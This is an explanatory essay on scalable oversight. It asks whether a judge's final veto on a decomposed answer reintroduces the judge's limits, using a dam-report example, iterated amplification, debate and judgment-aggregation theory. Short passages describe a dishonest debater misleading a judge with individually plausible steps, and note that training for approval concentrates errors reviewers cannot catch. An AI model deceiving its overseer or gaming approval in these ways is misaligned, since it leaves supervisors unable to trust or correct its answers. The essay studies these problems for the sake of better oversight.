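# Whether a final veto on a decomposed answer brings back the judge's limits

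## Why a hard question is split up, and why a final veto looks suspect

Decomposition is a way of answering a question that is too hard for one person or AI system to judge directly. Someone splits the question into subquestions that are easier to answer or check, finds a subanswer to each, and combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question (the assembled answer). AI safety researchers study decomposition as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot judge unaided. Many such schemes keep a judge at the end, a person or model whose verdict determines whether the assembled answer is accepted or, during training, rewarded.

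Suppose a water authority orders a four-hundred-page report on an old dam. A hydrologist checks the flood estimates, a structural engineer checks the stress calculations, a geologist checks the survey of the foundations, and all three sign off. The report concludes that the dam, which has stood for sixty years without trouble, has a one-in-five chance of failing in the next ten years. The authority's director finds this unbelievable. She cannot point to an error, but she has the power to reject the report. In decomposition terms, the specialists' findings are subanswers, the failure estimate is the assembled answer and the director is the judge. She uses a holistic veto if she rejects the estimate because it seems wrong as a whole, without naming a faulty step. The worry is that her veto brings back the limits of her own judgment, which were the reason the authority hired specialists.

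### Why people split questions

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by what a human supervisor can do. A person can label a photograph, and a system can learn by imitating the labels. A person cannot perform a backflip in a robot's body but can recognise a good one, and a system can learn from that person's ratings. In a third group of tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the person to detect. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, put economic policy and the security of a large computer network in this group. They call such tasks "beyond human scale" because a single human can neither perform them nor take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt.

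Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Learning from outcomes would mean waiting about ten years for each data point. So they divide the question into which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. They divide those questions again, until someone is estimating how often the service will break down or what comparable projects cost to build. A person still has to put the pieces together, and they note that this takes value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable.

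Task decomposition assumes that supervising a difficult problem reduces to supervising the solutions to its sub-problems and combining them, according to *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect some subquestions to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. They argue that splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how far that holds for the research tasks they consider.

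Two proposals from 2018 recur throughout this literature. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by asking copies of an AI model subquestions and combining their answers. The model then learns to imitate these combined answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case. The dispute narrows to a small point, and the judge rules on that point without having to survey the whole argument.

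### The dilemma

If the director can tell right assembled answers from wrong ones, the authority did not need to split the question, because it could have shown her any proposed estimate and asked her whether it was right. If she cannot, her disbelief is unrelated to whether the dam will fail, and she rejects answers for bad reasons. Worse, she is most likely to reject the answers that surprise her, and the authority hired specialists to learn things that she would not have worked out alone.

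The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. Irving and colleagues compare the gap to the one between P and NP, which are, roughly, the problems a computer can solve quickly and those whose solutions it can check quickly. The specialists may have had to split the question to produce an estimate at all, even if the director could recognise a sound one on sight. But the objection still holds for supervision, because someone who can reliably grade whole answers can already train a system by grading them.

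Both halves need a further premise, that a judge is either competent on the whole question or useless on it. A director who rejects half of the wrong reports and a tenth of the right ones is neither. Whether her veto improves accuracy depends on those two rates and on what share of the reports were right to begin with. Researchers' designs and experiments on amplification, debate and weak judges test this premise.

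Some recent evidence counts against it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gathered judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items relevant to overseeing AI, including factual questions, reasoning problems, possibly unsafe plans by AI agents and possibly deceptive model outputs. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. People working without help were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. People were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong and, working from these figures, on about 76% of the items it got right. These unaided people were well short of competent as judges, but much better than useless.

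Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so an in-between result was likely from the start. The raters also answered the items themselves rather than judging an answer that others had assembled. The figures show that in-between judges exist, but not how common they are on questions that need to be split up.

### Too little time, or too little understanding

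People split questions to get around two different limits on human supervision. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), supervision scales badly when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review its work, and when the agent operates outside the reviewer's expertise.

If the water authority's director had spent thirty years designing dams, she could assess the entire report herself in three free months, but she has only an afternoon. Reviewers with enough expertise but too little time are common. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, found that they settled for good-enough checks. They treated the agent's plan as a proxy for what it had done and test results as a proxy for correct code, and they mostly skimmed. The study presents this as a necessary adaptation to constraints, not as laziness.

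The first half of the dilemma does not hold for the dam designer. She is competent to judge the whole question, but splitting it was still worthwhile because it saved her three months. Her disbelief after an afternoon's reading draws on her experience with dams, but it may differ from the verdict she would have reached with more time.

If the authority's director had trained as an accountant, three months alone with the report would not help her much, since she would still misread the stress calculations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a person trying to judge a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The specialists on the dam report are only slightly better off than the accountant, because the hydrologist cannot vouch for the foundations either. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*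 (2025) is about this situation, in which no single expert can verify all of the work.

Lack of training is not the only cause. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, despite a lack of supporting evidence. Further reflection did not correct this belief, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

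The dilemma is worst for the accountant, because her final impression of the report depends on understanding she lacks. Shah and colleagues set a target that covers both limits. They want supervision as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. They also concede that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. If so, splitting the question would not be enough, and someone would have to model the bias and correct for it. An experiment in which the judge only lacks time to read is therefore weak evidence about a judge who would go wrong even after reading everything.

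### Grounds for rejecting an answer

Even the accountant may have a better reason for a veto than disbelief. She may notice, without having any opinion about the dam, that a table of flood levels takes its figures from a different river. This is a local check, which tests one step, or whether a few subanswers fit together, and requires no view on the whole question.

Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never met, that narrows to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". If both debaters accept three statements and disagree only on whether a fourth follows, a judge who knows basic mathematics can often tell whether it does without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking logic in words they do not understand.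 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this worry in its guarantees, which separately bound how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

The parts may also contradict each other. The hydrologist may have assumed that the spillway gates open during a flood, while the structural engineer assumed that they stay shut. The director can object without knowing which of them is right. Christiano and colleagues used a rule like this in their experiments on small computational puzzles, where a hand-coded program stood in for the person. To find the distance between two points in a network, the program first gets a subanswer for the next point along the route. If that point is not adjacent to the start, the program returns a question mark instead of a number. This check does not require the correct distance.

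Other failures of fit are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that all depend on the same assumption. Someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even if every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

The remaining reason to reject an answer is that its conclusion merely seems wrong, and the dilemma applies only to rejections on this ground. Irving and colleagues connect such rejections with belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. They also describe a case in which every step passes inspection but the result is still misleading. If a simulation involves chance at each step, a dishonest debater can pick chance events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely improbable outcome. An honest opponent can sometimes expose the trick by finding a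 quantity that evolves implausibly, but Irving and colleagues doubt that one always exists.

The dam report could go wrong in a similar way even if everyone were honest. Suppose the failure estimate is a product of five factors, and each specialist, out of caution, set a factor 50% above the best estimate, which a checker would let pass. The product would be about 7.6 times too high, turning a true chance of 2.6% into an estimate of 20%. The director's disbelief would then be correct, even though no single step is clearly faulty. This is a reason to give disbelief some weight, but it doesn't show that the accountant would disbelieve an estimate inflated by compounded caution more often than a sound but unfamiliar result.

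### What happens after a rejection

The damage from a mistaken veto depends on what happens next. The authority may go without an answer, as the program does when it returns a question mark. Irving and colleagues regard honest ignorance as fine and a successful lie as potentially disastrous. That comparison is less reassuring for the dam, which keeps holding back water whether or not anyone has an estimate.

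The director may instead replace the report's answer with her own, that the dam is sound. Her limits then return in full on every question where she does this. In Shi and colleagues' data, the human answer would have corrected an error by Sonnet on 12.7% of items and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 15.5%. Using the human answer in every disagreement would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

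She may instead send the question back and have the specialists recheck the factors she distrusts. This wastes some weeks of work if her doubt is mistaken, but may lead them to the compounded caution if it is justified. Shi and colleagues tested a scheme with a related loop, in which Google's Gemini model splits a task, suggests answers to the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. The model then either splits the unresolved parts further or assembles a final response for the person to review. Raters who worked this way were right slightly more often overall, 64.5% against 62.5%. But on questions that Gemini alone got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8%, against 36.2% for raters without help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not identify a causal effect. Still, the results give some reason to suspect that working through a model's subanswers makes a person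 worse at the final check of that model's work.

Sending the question back can also end up replacing the answer. If the director keeps returning the report until she believes it, she ends up with her own opinion. Something similar can happen when a judge's approval is the reward in training. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

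## How a weaker judge's veto changes accuracy

To see how much the director's veto can help or hurt, suppose the water authority builds a system that answers yes-or-no questions about its dams by splitting each question into parts. One question might be whether a given dam would survive a certain flood. The system answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, so its accuracy p is 0.8. The director then accepts or rejects each assembled answer as a whole. She rejects half of the wrong answers (a detection rate d of 0.5) and a fifth of the right ones (a false rejection rate f of 0.2).

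### Accuracy among accepted answers

The director rejects 100 of the 200 wrong answers and 160 of the 800 right ones. She accepts the other 740, of which 640 (86.5%) are right. Her veto raises accuracy by 6.5 percentage points among the answers she accepts, although 160 of her 260 rejections are mistakes.

In general, a share p(1 − f) of all answers is right and gets past the judge, and a share (1 − p)(1 − d) is wrong and gets past her. The accuracy of accepted answers is therefore

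A = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

A is greater than p when 1 − f is greater than p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d). Subtracting p(1 − f) from both sides leaves (1 − p)(1 − f) > (1 − p)(1 − d), which is true whenever d is greater than f. The judge only has to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. This condition does not contain p, so it is the same however much better the system is than the judge.

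This director is less accurate than the system. Her verdicts are correct 740 times in 1,000, counting the 640 right answers she accepts and the 100 wrong ones she rejects, while the system is correct 800 times. Her veto still raises accuracy among the accepted answers. A judge who rejected answers at random would have d equal to f, leaving accuracy at 80% while reducing the number of answers.

### After the rejection

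If the authority gives no answer where the director objects, it answers 74% of the questions and gets 86.5% of those right. It gives 640 right answers instead of 800, and 100 wrong ones instead of 200. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, and a missing answer does neither, the veto is worthwhile when 100c > 160, or c > 1.6. In general, it is worthwhile when c > pf / [(1 − p)d], where p is the accuracy without the veto, and f and d are the shares of right and wrong answers the director objects to. Irving and colleagues, who prefer honest ignorance to a successful lie, in effect assume a very large c.

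If the director instead replaces every answer she rejects with its opposite, 100 wrong answers become right and 160 right answers become wrong. The total falls from 800 right to 740, which is also the number of her correct verdicts. The two numbers must match because replacing a rejected "yes" with "no" is the same as giving her own answer. The authority ends up with her answer to every question, so the system's work makes no difference to the result.

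Replacement helps only when it corrects more answers than it spoils, so (1 − p)d must be greater than pf. Rearranged, the condition is

d/f > p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.8 the right-hand side is 4, but the director's ratio is only 2.5. Against Sonnet, Shi and colleagues' raters had a ratio of about 1.5 but needed 1.9.

The required ratio rises steeply as the system improves. In the table, only the system changes, while the director stays at d = 0.5 and f = 0.2.

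| System's accuracy | Accuracy of accepted answers | Right answers rejected per wrong answer rejected | Accuracy if she replaces what she rejects | d/f needed for replacement to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.5% | 1.6 | 74.0% | 4 |
| 90% | 93.5% | 3.6 | 77.0% | 9 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 39.6 | 79.7% | 99 |

If a system is 99% accurate, replacing the answers a director rejects lowers accuracy once she rejects more than about 1% of the right ones, even if she catches every error. Withholding the rejected answers still raises accuracy among the rest, but by only 0.4 points when she discards 198 right answers to remove five wrong ones.

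A rejected answer is also easiest to replace when the question is yes-or-no, because anyone who correctly rejects one answer knows the other. If the question is how high the water will rise, a director who correctly rejects the system's figure still has to find a better one.

A third option is to send the question back until the director accepts an answer. If each new attempt has an 80% chance of being right, and she judges it at the same rates, both independent of earlier rounds, she accepts 74% of the answers in each round. Of those she accepts, 86.5% are right. Every question eventually gets an answer, 865 of the 1,000 are right, and the average question takes 1.35 attempts.

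This result depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose the system makes the same mistake each time it tries a question. The director accepts about half of the remaining wrong answers in each round, so after enough rounds she has accepted all 200, and the authority is back at 80% despite the extra attempts. If instead the system's attempts vary but the director has a fixed opinion on each question, she sends each question back until the answer agrees with her, and 740 answers are right, the same as if she had written them herself. Retries can fix a random slip in a calculation, but they can't fix an error caused by a missing survey unless someone does the survey.

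### Right answers that look wrong

The rates d and f are averages, and a judge's performance may vary widely between kinds of question. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 questions have right answers that look implausible, as the dam report's failure estimate did. The system is still right on 80 of them, but the director rejects 70% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones. She accepts 24 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted answers falls from 80% to 57%.

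Her overall rates don't show this. If they are still 0.5 and 0.2 across all 1,000 questions, she accepts 616 right answers and 82 wrong ones on the other 900, so 88% of the answers she accepts there are right. The 100 implausible questions are a tenth of the total but account for 56 of her 160 mistaken rejections. If she replaces the answers she rejects, only 26 of those 100 questions end up with right answers.

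The objection to the holistic veto is correct on these questions. To find the problem, someone would have to test the director separately on surprising answers that are known to be right. The rates can also change over time, since training a system to win a judge's approval may lower the judge's detection rate.

### When the assembled answer is less reliable than the judge

Splitting a question does not guarantee a more reliable answer. Suppose an answer requires ten steps to all be right, and each step is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%.

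The questions in this comparison ask for a number, so a faulty step almost always gives a wrong answer and lucky guesses are kept out. A director who could find the right number unaided on half of the questions would do better than a system whose steps are each right 90% of the time, and much worse than one whose steps are each right 99% of the time. She and the system would be equally accurate if each step were right 93.3% of the time. At 90%, the authority should therefore trust her over the system, and the worry about her limits is misplaced.

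Checking the steps can help far more than a veto at the end. The director's veto, at her usual rates, raises accuracy among accepted answers from 35% to 46%. A specialist could instead check each step, rejecting 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, and order a fresh, independent attempt after each rejection. Each accepted step would then be 98.8% likely to be right, and all ten would be right 89% of the time. The advantage depends on steps being easier to judge than whole answers. A checker who judged steps no better than the director judges whole answers would raise accuracy only to 51%.

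As with the compounded caution in the dam report, a wrong answer of this kind may contain no step that looks faulty. Suppose an answer depends on ten steps, each 90% likely to be right. Someone who knew the final answer was false, and therefore that at least one step was wrong, would still have good reason to trust each step taken alone, because each would be about 85% likely to be right.

### Voting on the parts or on the whole

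A similar conflict arises when several people judge both the parts and the whole. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a three-judge court, an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
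| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly from their own views, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Only judge 3 belongs to both majorities. Kornhauser and Sager admitted that they had no clear understanding of how a court should proceed in such cases (quoted in Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012). The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma.

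Under premise-based voting, the group votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, so the defendant is liable. The defendant is not liable under conclusion-based voting, where members vote only on the conclusion. Premise-based voting is a form of decomposition, and a court that let a vote on liability override the derived result would add a holistic veto.

A majority can even accept every premise while everyone rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so every premise wins by two votes to one, but all three employees reject the purchase. With an "or" rule, a majority can accept the conclusion while rejecting each ground for it. In a case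 from *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession is enough for a retrial. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither, so two of the three judges favour a retrial.

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, found that premise-based voting is always better than conclusion-based voting at reaching the truth for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake along the way. If only the final verdict matters, premise-based voting is still usually better, but not always.

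*Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the paper, sets out the model. Every voter has the same chance of judging each premise correctly, voters make mistakes independently, and each voter's view of the conclusion follows from their views of the premises. If a majority of voters get both premises right, then a majority must be right on each premise. The reverse does not hold, because the two majorities may consist of different people. Premise-based voting therefore does better when the group must reach the right conclusion for the right reasons.

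Conclusion-based voting can be more accurate than premise-based voting, judged only on the verdict and not the reasons for it, when there are few voters, they are not very competent, and the premises are seldom true. Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time on each of two premises, and each premise is true half the time. The model's formulas give an accuracy of 73.4% for conclusion-based voting and 71.0% for premise-based voting. If the voters are right 80% of the time, premise-based voting is more accurate, at 90.1% compared with 89.1%.

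Bovens and Rabinowicz explain the exception by noting that some voters reach the right verdict by mistake. A voter who accepts the false premise and rejects the true one still correctly votes "no" on the conclusion. The advantage of conclusion-based voting is less impressive than it looks, because the conclusion in this example is false three-quarters of the time, and a committee that always voted "no" would score 75%. When the conclusion is true, the 60% voters recognise it in 42% of cases by voting on premises and in only 30% by voting on the conclusion. Conclusion-based voting gains accuracy here because it produces "no" more often, which also makes it a poor way to find out that something surprising is true.

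List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* shows how strong this tendency can become. It measures separately how often someone accepts a true conclusion and how often they decline to accept a false one. For a judge reviewing a "yes" answer, these rates are 1 − f and d. If a person is right on each of k premises with probability r, and accepts the conclusion only after accepting all of them, they accept a true conclusion with probability rᵏ. With ten premises and 90% accuracy on each, that is again 35%, so a careful reviewer who worked through all ten steps alone would reject 65% of the correct "yes" answers.

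Adding reviewers can make this worse. If each voter recognises a true conclusion less than half the time, the chance that a group voting on the conclusion will accept it falls towards zero as the group grows. To avoid this, voters must be right on each premise more than 71% of the time with two premises, or 79% with three. Under premise-based voting, a large enough group almost always gets the conclusion right as long as its members do better than chance on each premise and make their errors independently.

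List also considers dividing the premises among specialists, as the authority did with the dam report. Each premise then gets fewer votes, so the specialists must be more accurate. With two premises and 50 people who are each right 60% of the time, dividing the premises makes the group more accurate if specialising raises each person's accuracy above about 64%. List stresses that the necessary gain is typically small, but it grows with the number of premises and with people's starting accuracy. With four premises and 52 people who start at 75%, specialists must reach about 91%.

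Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object to one of Bovens and Rabinowicz's comparisons. It set premise-based voting against a rule that accepted a complete set of judgements only if more than half of the voters held exactly that set, and it counted every case without such a majority as an error. Hartmann and Sprenger replace that rule with one that picks the most popular complete set, and premise-based voting still does better. They prove that if voters do better than chance, premise-based voting is the best method of getting all the premises and the conclusion right, among methods with no built-in preference for any particular answer. If voters do worse than chance, it is less accurate than the rule that picks the most popular set. The margin is often small. The proof also concerns getting everything right, so conclusion-based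 voting can still do better where only the conclusion matters.

### Ways out of the conflict

List and Pettit ask whether a different voting rule could avoid such conflicts. They require the rule to work for any combination of consistent individual views, give all members equal weight, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. They prove that no such rule can always produce group judgements that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them, so a group has to give up one of these requirements.

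A group can avoid inconsistency by giving one person the authority to decide. List and Pettit suggest that, realistically, this person might decide only when a conflict arises, and that members might have a right of appeal. This is close to the director's position. It guarantees a consistent result but not an accurate one, because the group's answers to the disputed questions are only as reliable as the person who settles them.

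Another is to endorse only propositions with very broad support. If a group votes on k propositions and endorses only those with a majority larger than (k − 1)/k, its judgements will never contradict each other. The court votes on three propositions, so more than two-thirds of the judges must agree, which means all three. It would then endorse nothing in the table, not even that there was a contract. List and Pettit think few groups could work this way, because they would rarely be able to act.

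A group may also give some propositions priority. Premise-based voting prioritizes the premises, but the court could instead keep its verdict on liability and conclude that the majority must be wrong about the contract or the breach. List and Pettit regard this as a legitimate way to restore consistency, and they find no independent way to tell which propositions should count as premises. Working back from the verdict turns disbelief in the conclusion into doubt about the steps. This is more useful to the specialists than a bare rejection, but it does not show which premise the court should drop.

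The choice of premises can change the answer. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an abstract example, which can be applied to a dam. Suppose the dam is safe if at least one of its two spillways works and at least one of its two power supplies works. One engineer trusts only the first spillway, another trusts only the second, and a third trusts neither. A majority rejects each spillway, but a majority also agrees that at least one of them works. If the engineers are divided in the same way over the power supplies, a vote on the four components finds the dam unsafe, while a vote on the two broader questions finds it safe. A direct vote on the dam's safety does not depend on how finely the question is split.

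Removing the final veto may not stop a judge from blocking answers she disbelieves. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that under premise-based voting, a member can vote against a premise she accepts in order to block a conclusion she rejects. A director who may reject only individual steps could likewise reject a step she accepts because she disbelieves the report as a whole, and her veto of the report would then look like an objection to one step.

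### Judging the same premises twice

In the court, judge 1 votes against liability only because he thinks there was no breach, so his vote on liability adds no information to his vote on the breach. The other two judges' votes on liability also add nothing to their votes on the premises. The majority against liability is therefore not additional evidence that the derived verdict is wrong, because it only combines the same six votes on the premises differently.

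Suppose the director had voted against the flood estimate on a panel that approved it. If she then rejects the whole report because she still distrusts that estimate, her doubt counts twice, and the second time it overrides the majority. Her veto would add new information if it rested on something the panel had not considered, such as water-pressure readings from inside the dam.

A judge can share the specialists' errors without having voted on any premise, perhaps because they all learned from the same textbook. In each version of the invented case below, the director gives 740 correct verdicts in 1,000, and only the questions she gets wrong change. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she detects 74% of wrong answers and rejects 26% of right ones, and accuracy among accepted answers is 91.9%. With the original rates, d = 0.5 and f = 0.2, she errs more often on the questions the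 system gets wrong, and accuracy is 86.5%. If she accepts all 200 of the system's wrong answers and rejects 60 right ones, accuracy falls to 78.7%, which is lower than with no veto.

Some overlap is tolerable. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a majority can still be more trustworthy than a single voter when opinion leaders sway everyone, as long as their influence is not overwhelming. But the director's overall accuracy of 74% does not show which of the three versions applies to her. To find out, the authority would have to test her on answers already known to be right or wrong, and compare how often she rejects each kind.

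## Iterated amplification: rejection by a person who has assistants

The director's detection rate and false rejection rate can change. In iterated amplification, the person who accepts or rejects an answer works with copies of an AI model. If the director doubts the dam report, then before deciding she can ask the copies where the one-in-five figure came from.

### How the training works

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. Their version of the method runs four processes side by side:

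1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help her answer it. A copy of X answers. H reads the subanswer, asks another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer to the original question.
2. Another model, H′, learns from records of these sessions to predict what H would ask next and what she would finally answer.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with copies of X, answers many more questions than H has time for.
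4. X learns to predict the resulting answers from the questions alone.

At first X answers at random, so its subanswers are useless and H can only answer the questions she could answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X has learned to answer, X learns to copy the new answers too, and the cycle continues. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H without having to split the question.

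The game-playing program AlphaZero improves through a similar loop. Its search finds better moves than its neural network would pick alone, and the network learns to imitate the search. But the rules of chess determine who won, while iterated amplification has no such outside score. The standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H combines the subanswers, and if she combines them badly, nothing else in the training corrects her.

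### Combining subanswers already takes judgement

In the transit example, suppose the copies of X report that a tram network would carry 20% more passengers than a bus network, cost 30% more and disrupt the city centre for two years. No formula turns these findings into a choice, so H has to decide how much two years of disruption matters. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn such value judgements from her along with the facts.

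H writes the final answer, so she can already write "buses", "trams" or "I can't tell", and a right to veto the assembled answer gives her no new kind of power. If she finds it hard to believe that trams are better, she can give the disruption slightly more weight and arrive at buses without rejecting anything. Anyone reading the record later would see an ordinary value judgement. Bovens and Rabinowicz noticed the same possibility in premise-based voting.

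H has much less room to apply her values on other questions. If the failure estimate for the dam is a product of five factors, it has one correct value, whatever her values are. Refusing to accept it is a separate act that is easier to notice. A rule against holistic vetoes would therefore restrain her on the dam but make almost no difference to the choice between trams and buses.

H may not be the one who decides, either. X's training answers come from sessions in which H′, a model that imitates H, stands in for her, so H′ makes most of the rejections during training. Christiano and colleagues also expect X to eventually help weigh the considerations, and suggest that a final copy of X could answer the main question using the subanswers.

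### A test on five puzzles

In the 2018 experiment, where a hand-coded program played H, X was a small neural network that learned each type of puzzle from scratch.

| Task | What X had to work out | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after the same reshuffling of up to 64 items, repeated up to 63 times | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
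| Union find | The label belonging to the cluster that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

The reshuffling puzzle shows how simple the splitting was. To find where an item goes after 20 reshuffles, H asks where it goes after 10, and then where an item in that new position goes after 10 more. The second subanswer is the answer to the original question, so H doesn't have to weigh anything.

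X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed slightly more training steps at worst, and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct examples, which would be too expensive to have an expert write. Amplification needed only thousands of calls to H, because learning to split a puzzle is much easier than learning to solve it.

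Christiano and colleagues say that these results provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The program never split a puzzle badly or misread a subanswer. When it needed a basic fact, such as whether a link existed between two points, it received the correct answer immediately. It also had no estimate of how far apart two points should be, so it could not reject an answer as implausible. The experiment therefore tests amplification with local checks and does not show how a holistic veto would affect it.

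### A question mark instead of a number

The program could still reject, by returning "?" whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. To find the distance from point A to point Y, it works as follows:

1. Check whether a link runs directly from A to Y. If so, the distance is 1.
2. Otherwise, ask X for the first stop on the way from A to Y.
3. Check whether a link runs from A to that stop. If not, return "?".
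4. Ask X for the distance from that stop to Y, and add 1.

Suppose the shortest route runs from A through B and C to Y, a distance of 3. If X gives C as the first stop, the program finds no link from A to C and returns "?".

The check misses other mistakes. Suppose A also links to D, and Y is five steps from D. If X names D as the first stop and correctly gives the remaining distance as 5, the program accepts this and returns 6. If X correctly names B but puts it four steps from Y instead of two, the program returns 5.

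On the other hand, the program almost never rejects a correct distance. It can do so only if X names an impossible first stop but would still have given the right number by chance. Even a low detection rate therefore raises accuracy among the answers the program accepts. A director who rejects a fifth of right answers has to catch many more errors to raise accuracy as much.

The program handles a bad first stop differently when the question is which first stop to take. It asks X for one candidate, then gets another either by asking X again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. If A has a link to only one of the candidates, the program returns that one. If A has links to both, it asks X for distances and returns the closer one. If A has a link to neither, it returns a random neighbour of A. Here the program does replace a rejected answer, but with a permissible guess rather than an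 answer it worked out independently.

A "?" also isn't necessarily permanent. X trains on each question-answer pair about ten times before the pair is removed from the dataset. Later attempts use a more capable X, whose suggested first stop is more likely to pass the check. Christiano and colleagues excluded question marks when they measured X's progress, because X could easily predict them and so appear accurate without having mastered the puzzle.

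A person may still disbelieve an answer after the subanswers improve. Better subanswers remove the program's reason for returning "?", but a correct and well-supported estimate of the dam's risk can surprise the director as much as a careless one. If she refuses it every time, X will learn to predict her refusal.

### A judge who can ask why

Defenders of amplification reply that the person who rejects an answer no longer has the limits that made splitting the question necessary, because she can use her assistants to examine her own doubt.

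In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) says that with unlimited data, model size and training time, X would reproduce what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". This is an enormous tree of people, each of whom answers a question by consulting others. If the person at the top finds an answer hard to believe, she can ask the tree a further question about it.

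Suppose the director asks how much the dam's sixty safe years count against the report. If the chance of failure had been 20% per decade, the dam would have had about a 26% chance (0.8^6) of surviving all six decades. If it had been 2.6% per decade, which is the estimate without the specialists' compounded caution, the chance of survival would have been about 85%. The safe record favours the lower estimate by about 3.3 to 1. This is a good reason to recheck the report but a weak reason to reject it, and an even weaker one if the dam has deteriorated recently.

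She then asks how the specialists chose their figures. Her assistants tell her that each of the five factors is 50% above the best estimate, so she can now say what is wrong with the report. If they had found nothing, she would at least know that she had only modest evidence for her disbelief. Either way, her decision depends on more than her first impression.

But this only works if the assistants can find errors that the specialists missed. If copies of one model wrote the report and answer her questions about it, they may repeat the report's mistakes and reassure her. Shi and colleagues' results with Gemini's subanswers give some reason for this concern.

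Christiano and colleagues need the assistants to help only a little. If ten copies of X working together did only 10% better than one copy, X would still have something better than itself to imitate. They point out that copies can work one after another, which helps on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and that copies have no office politics or conflicting preferences to manage.

X has to keep some of these gains when it learns to imitate the combined system, and in the experiments it was always less accurate than that system. If teamwork improved answers by 10% on some measure in each round, X would have to lose less than about 9% in imitation for the cycle to make progress.

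H can also stop the progress herself. If she replaces every answer she finds implausible with her own opinion, X learns her opinion, and no later round improves on it for those questions. Occasional bad rejections probably do less harm than a consistent prejudice, because a model that learns from many examples tends to smooth over inconsistent ones and learns a consistent pattern much more easily.

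False rejections can also add up within the tree. Working out 32 reshuffles by repeated halving takes 31 combinations if nobody reuses a result. Suppose the people in HCH wrongly and independently refused to answer at 1% of these combinations, and each refusal left the question above it unanswered. An answer would reach the top only 73% of the time. If each person refused as often as the director, who rejects a fifth of right answers, an answer would reach the top about once in a thousand attempts. A veto that is tolerable at the end of a process could therefore be ruinous if everyone in the tree had one, although people could ask again or work around a missing subanswer.

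### When the model learns to judge the whole

X need not learn to split problems the way H did. Christiano and colleagues note that it may instead learn heuristics that treat a problem as a whole. They welcome this, because dividing an interesting problem into pieces and solving them independently can be much less efficient.

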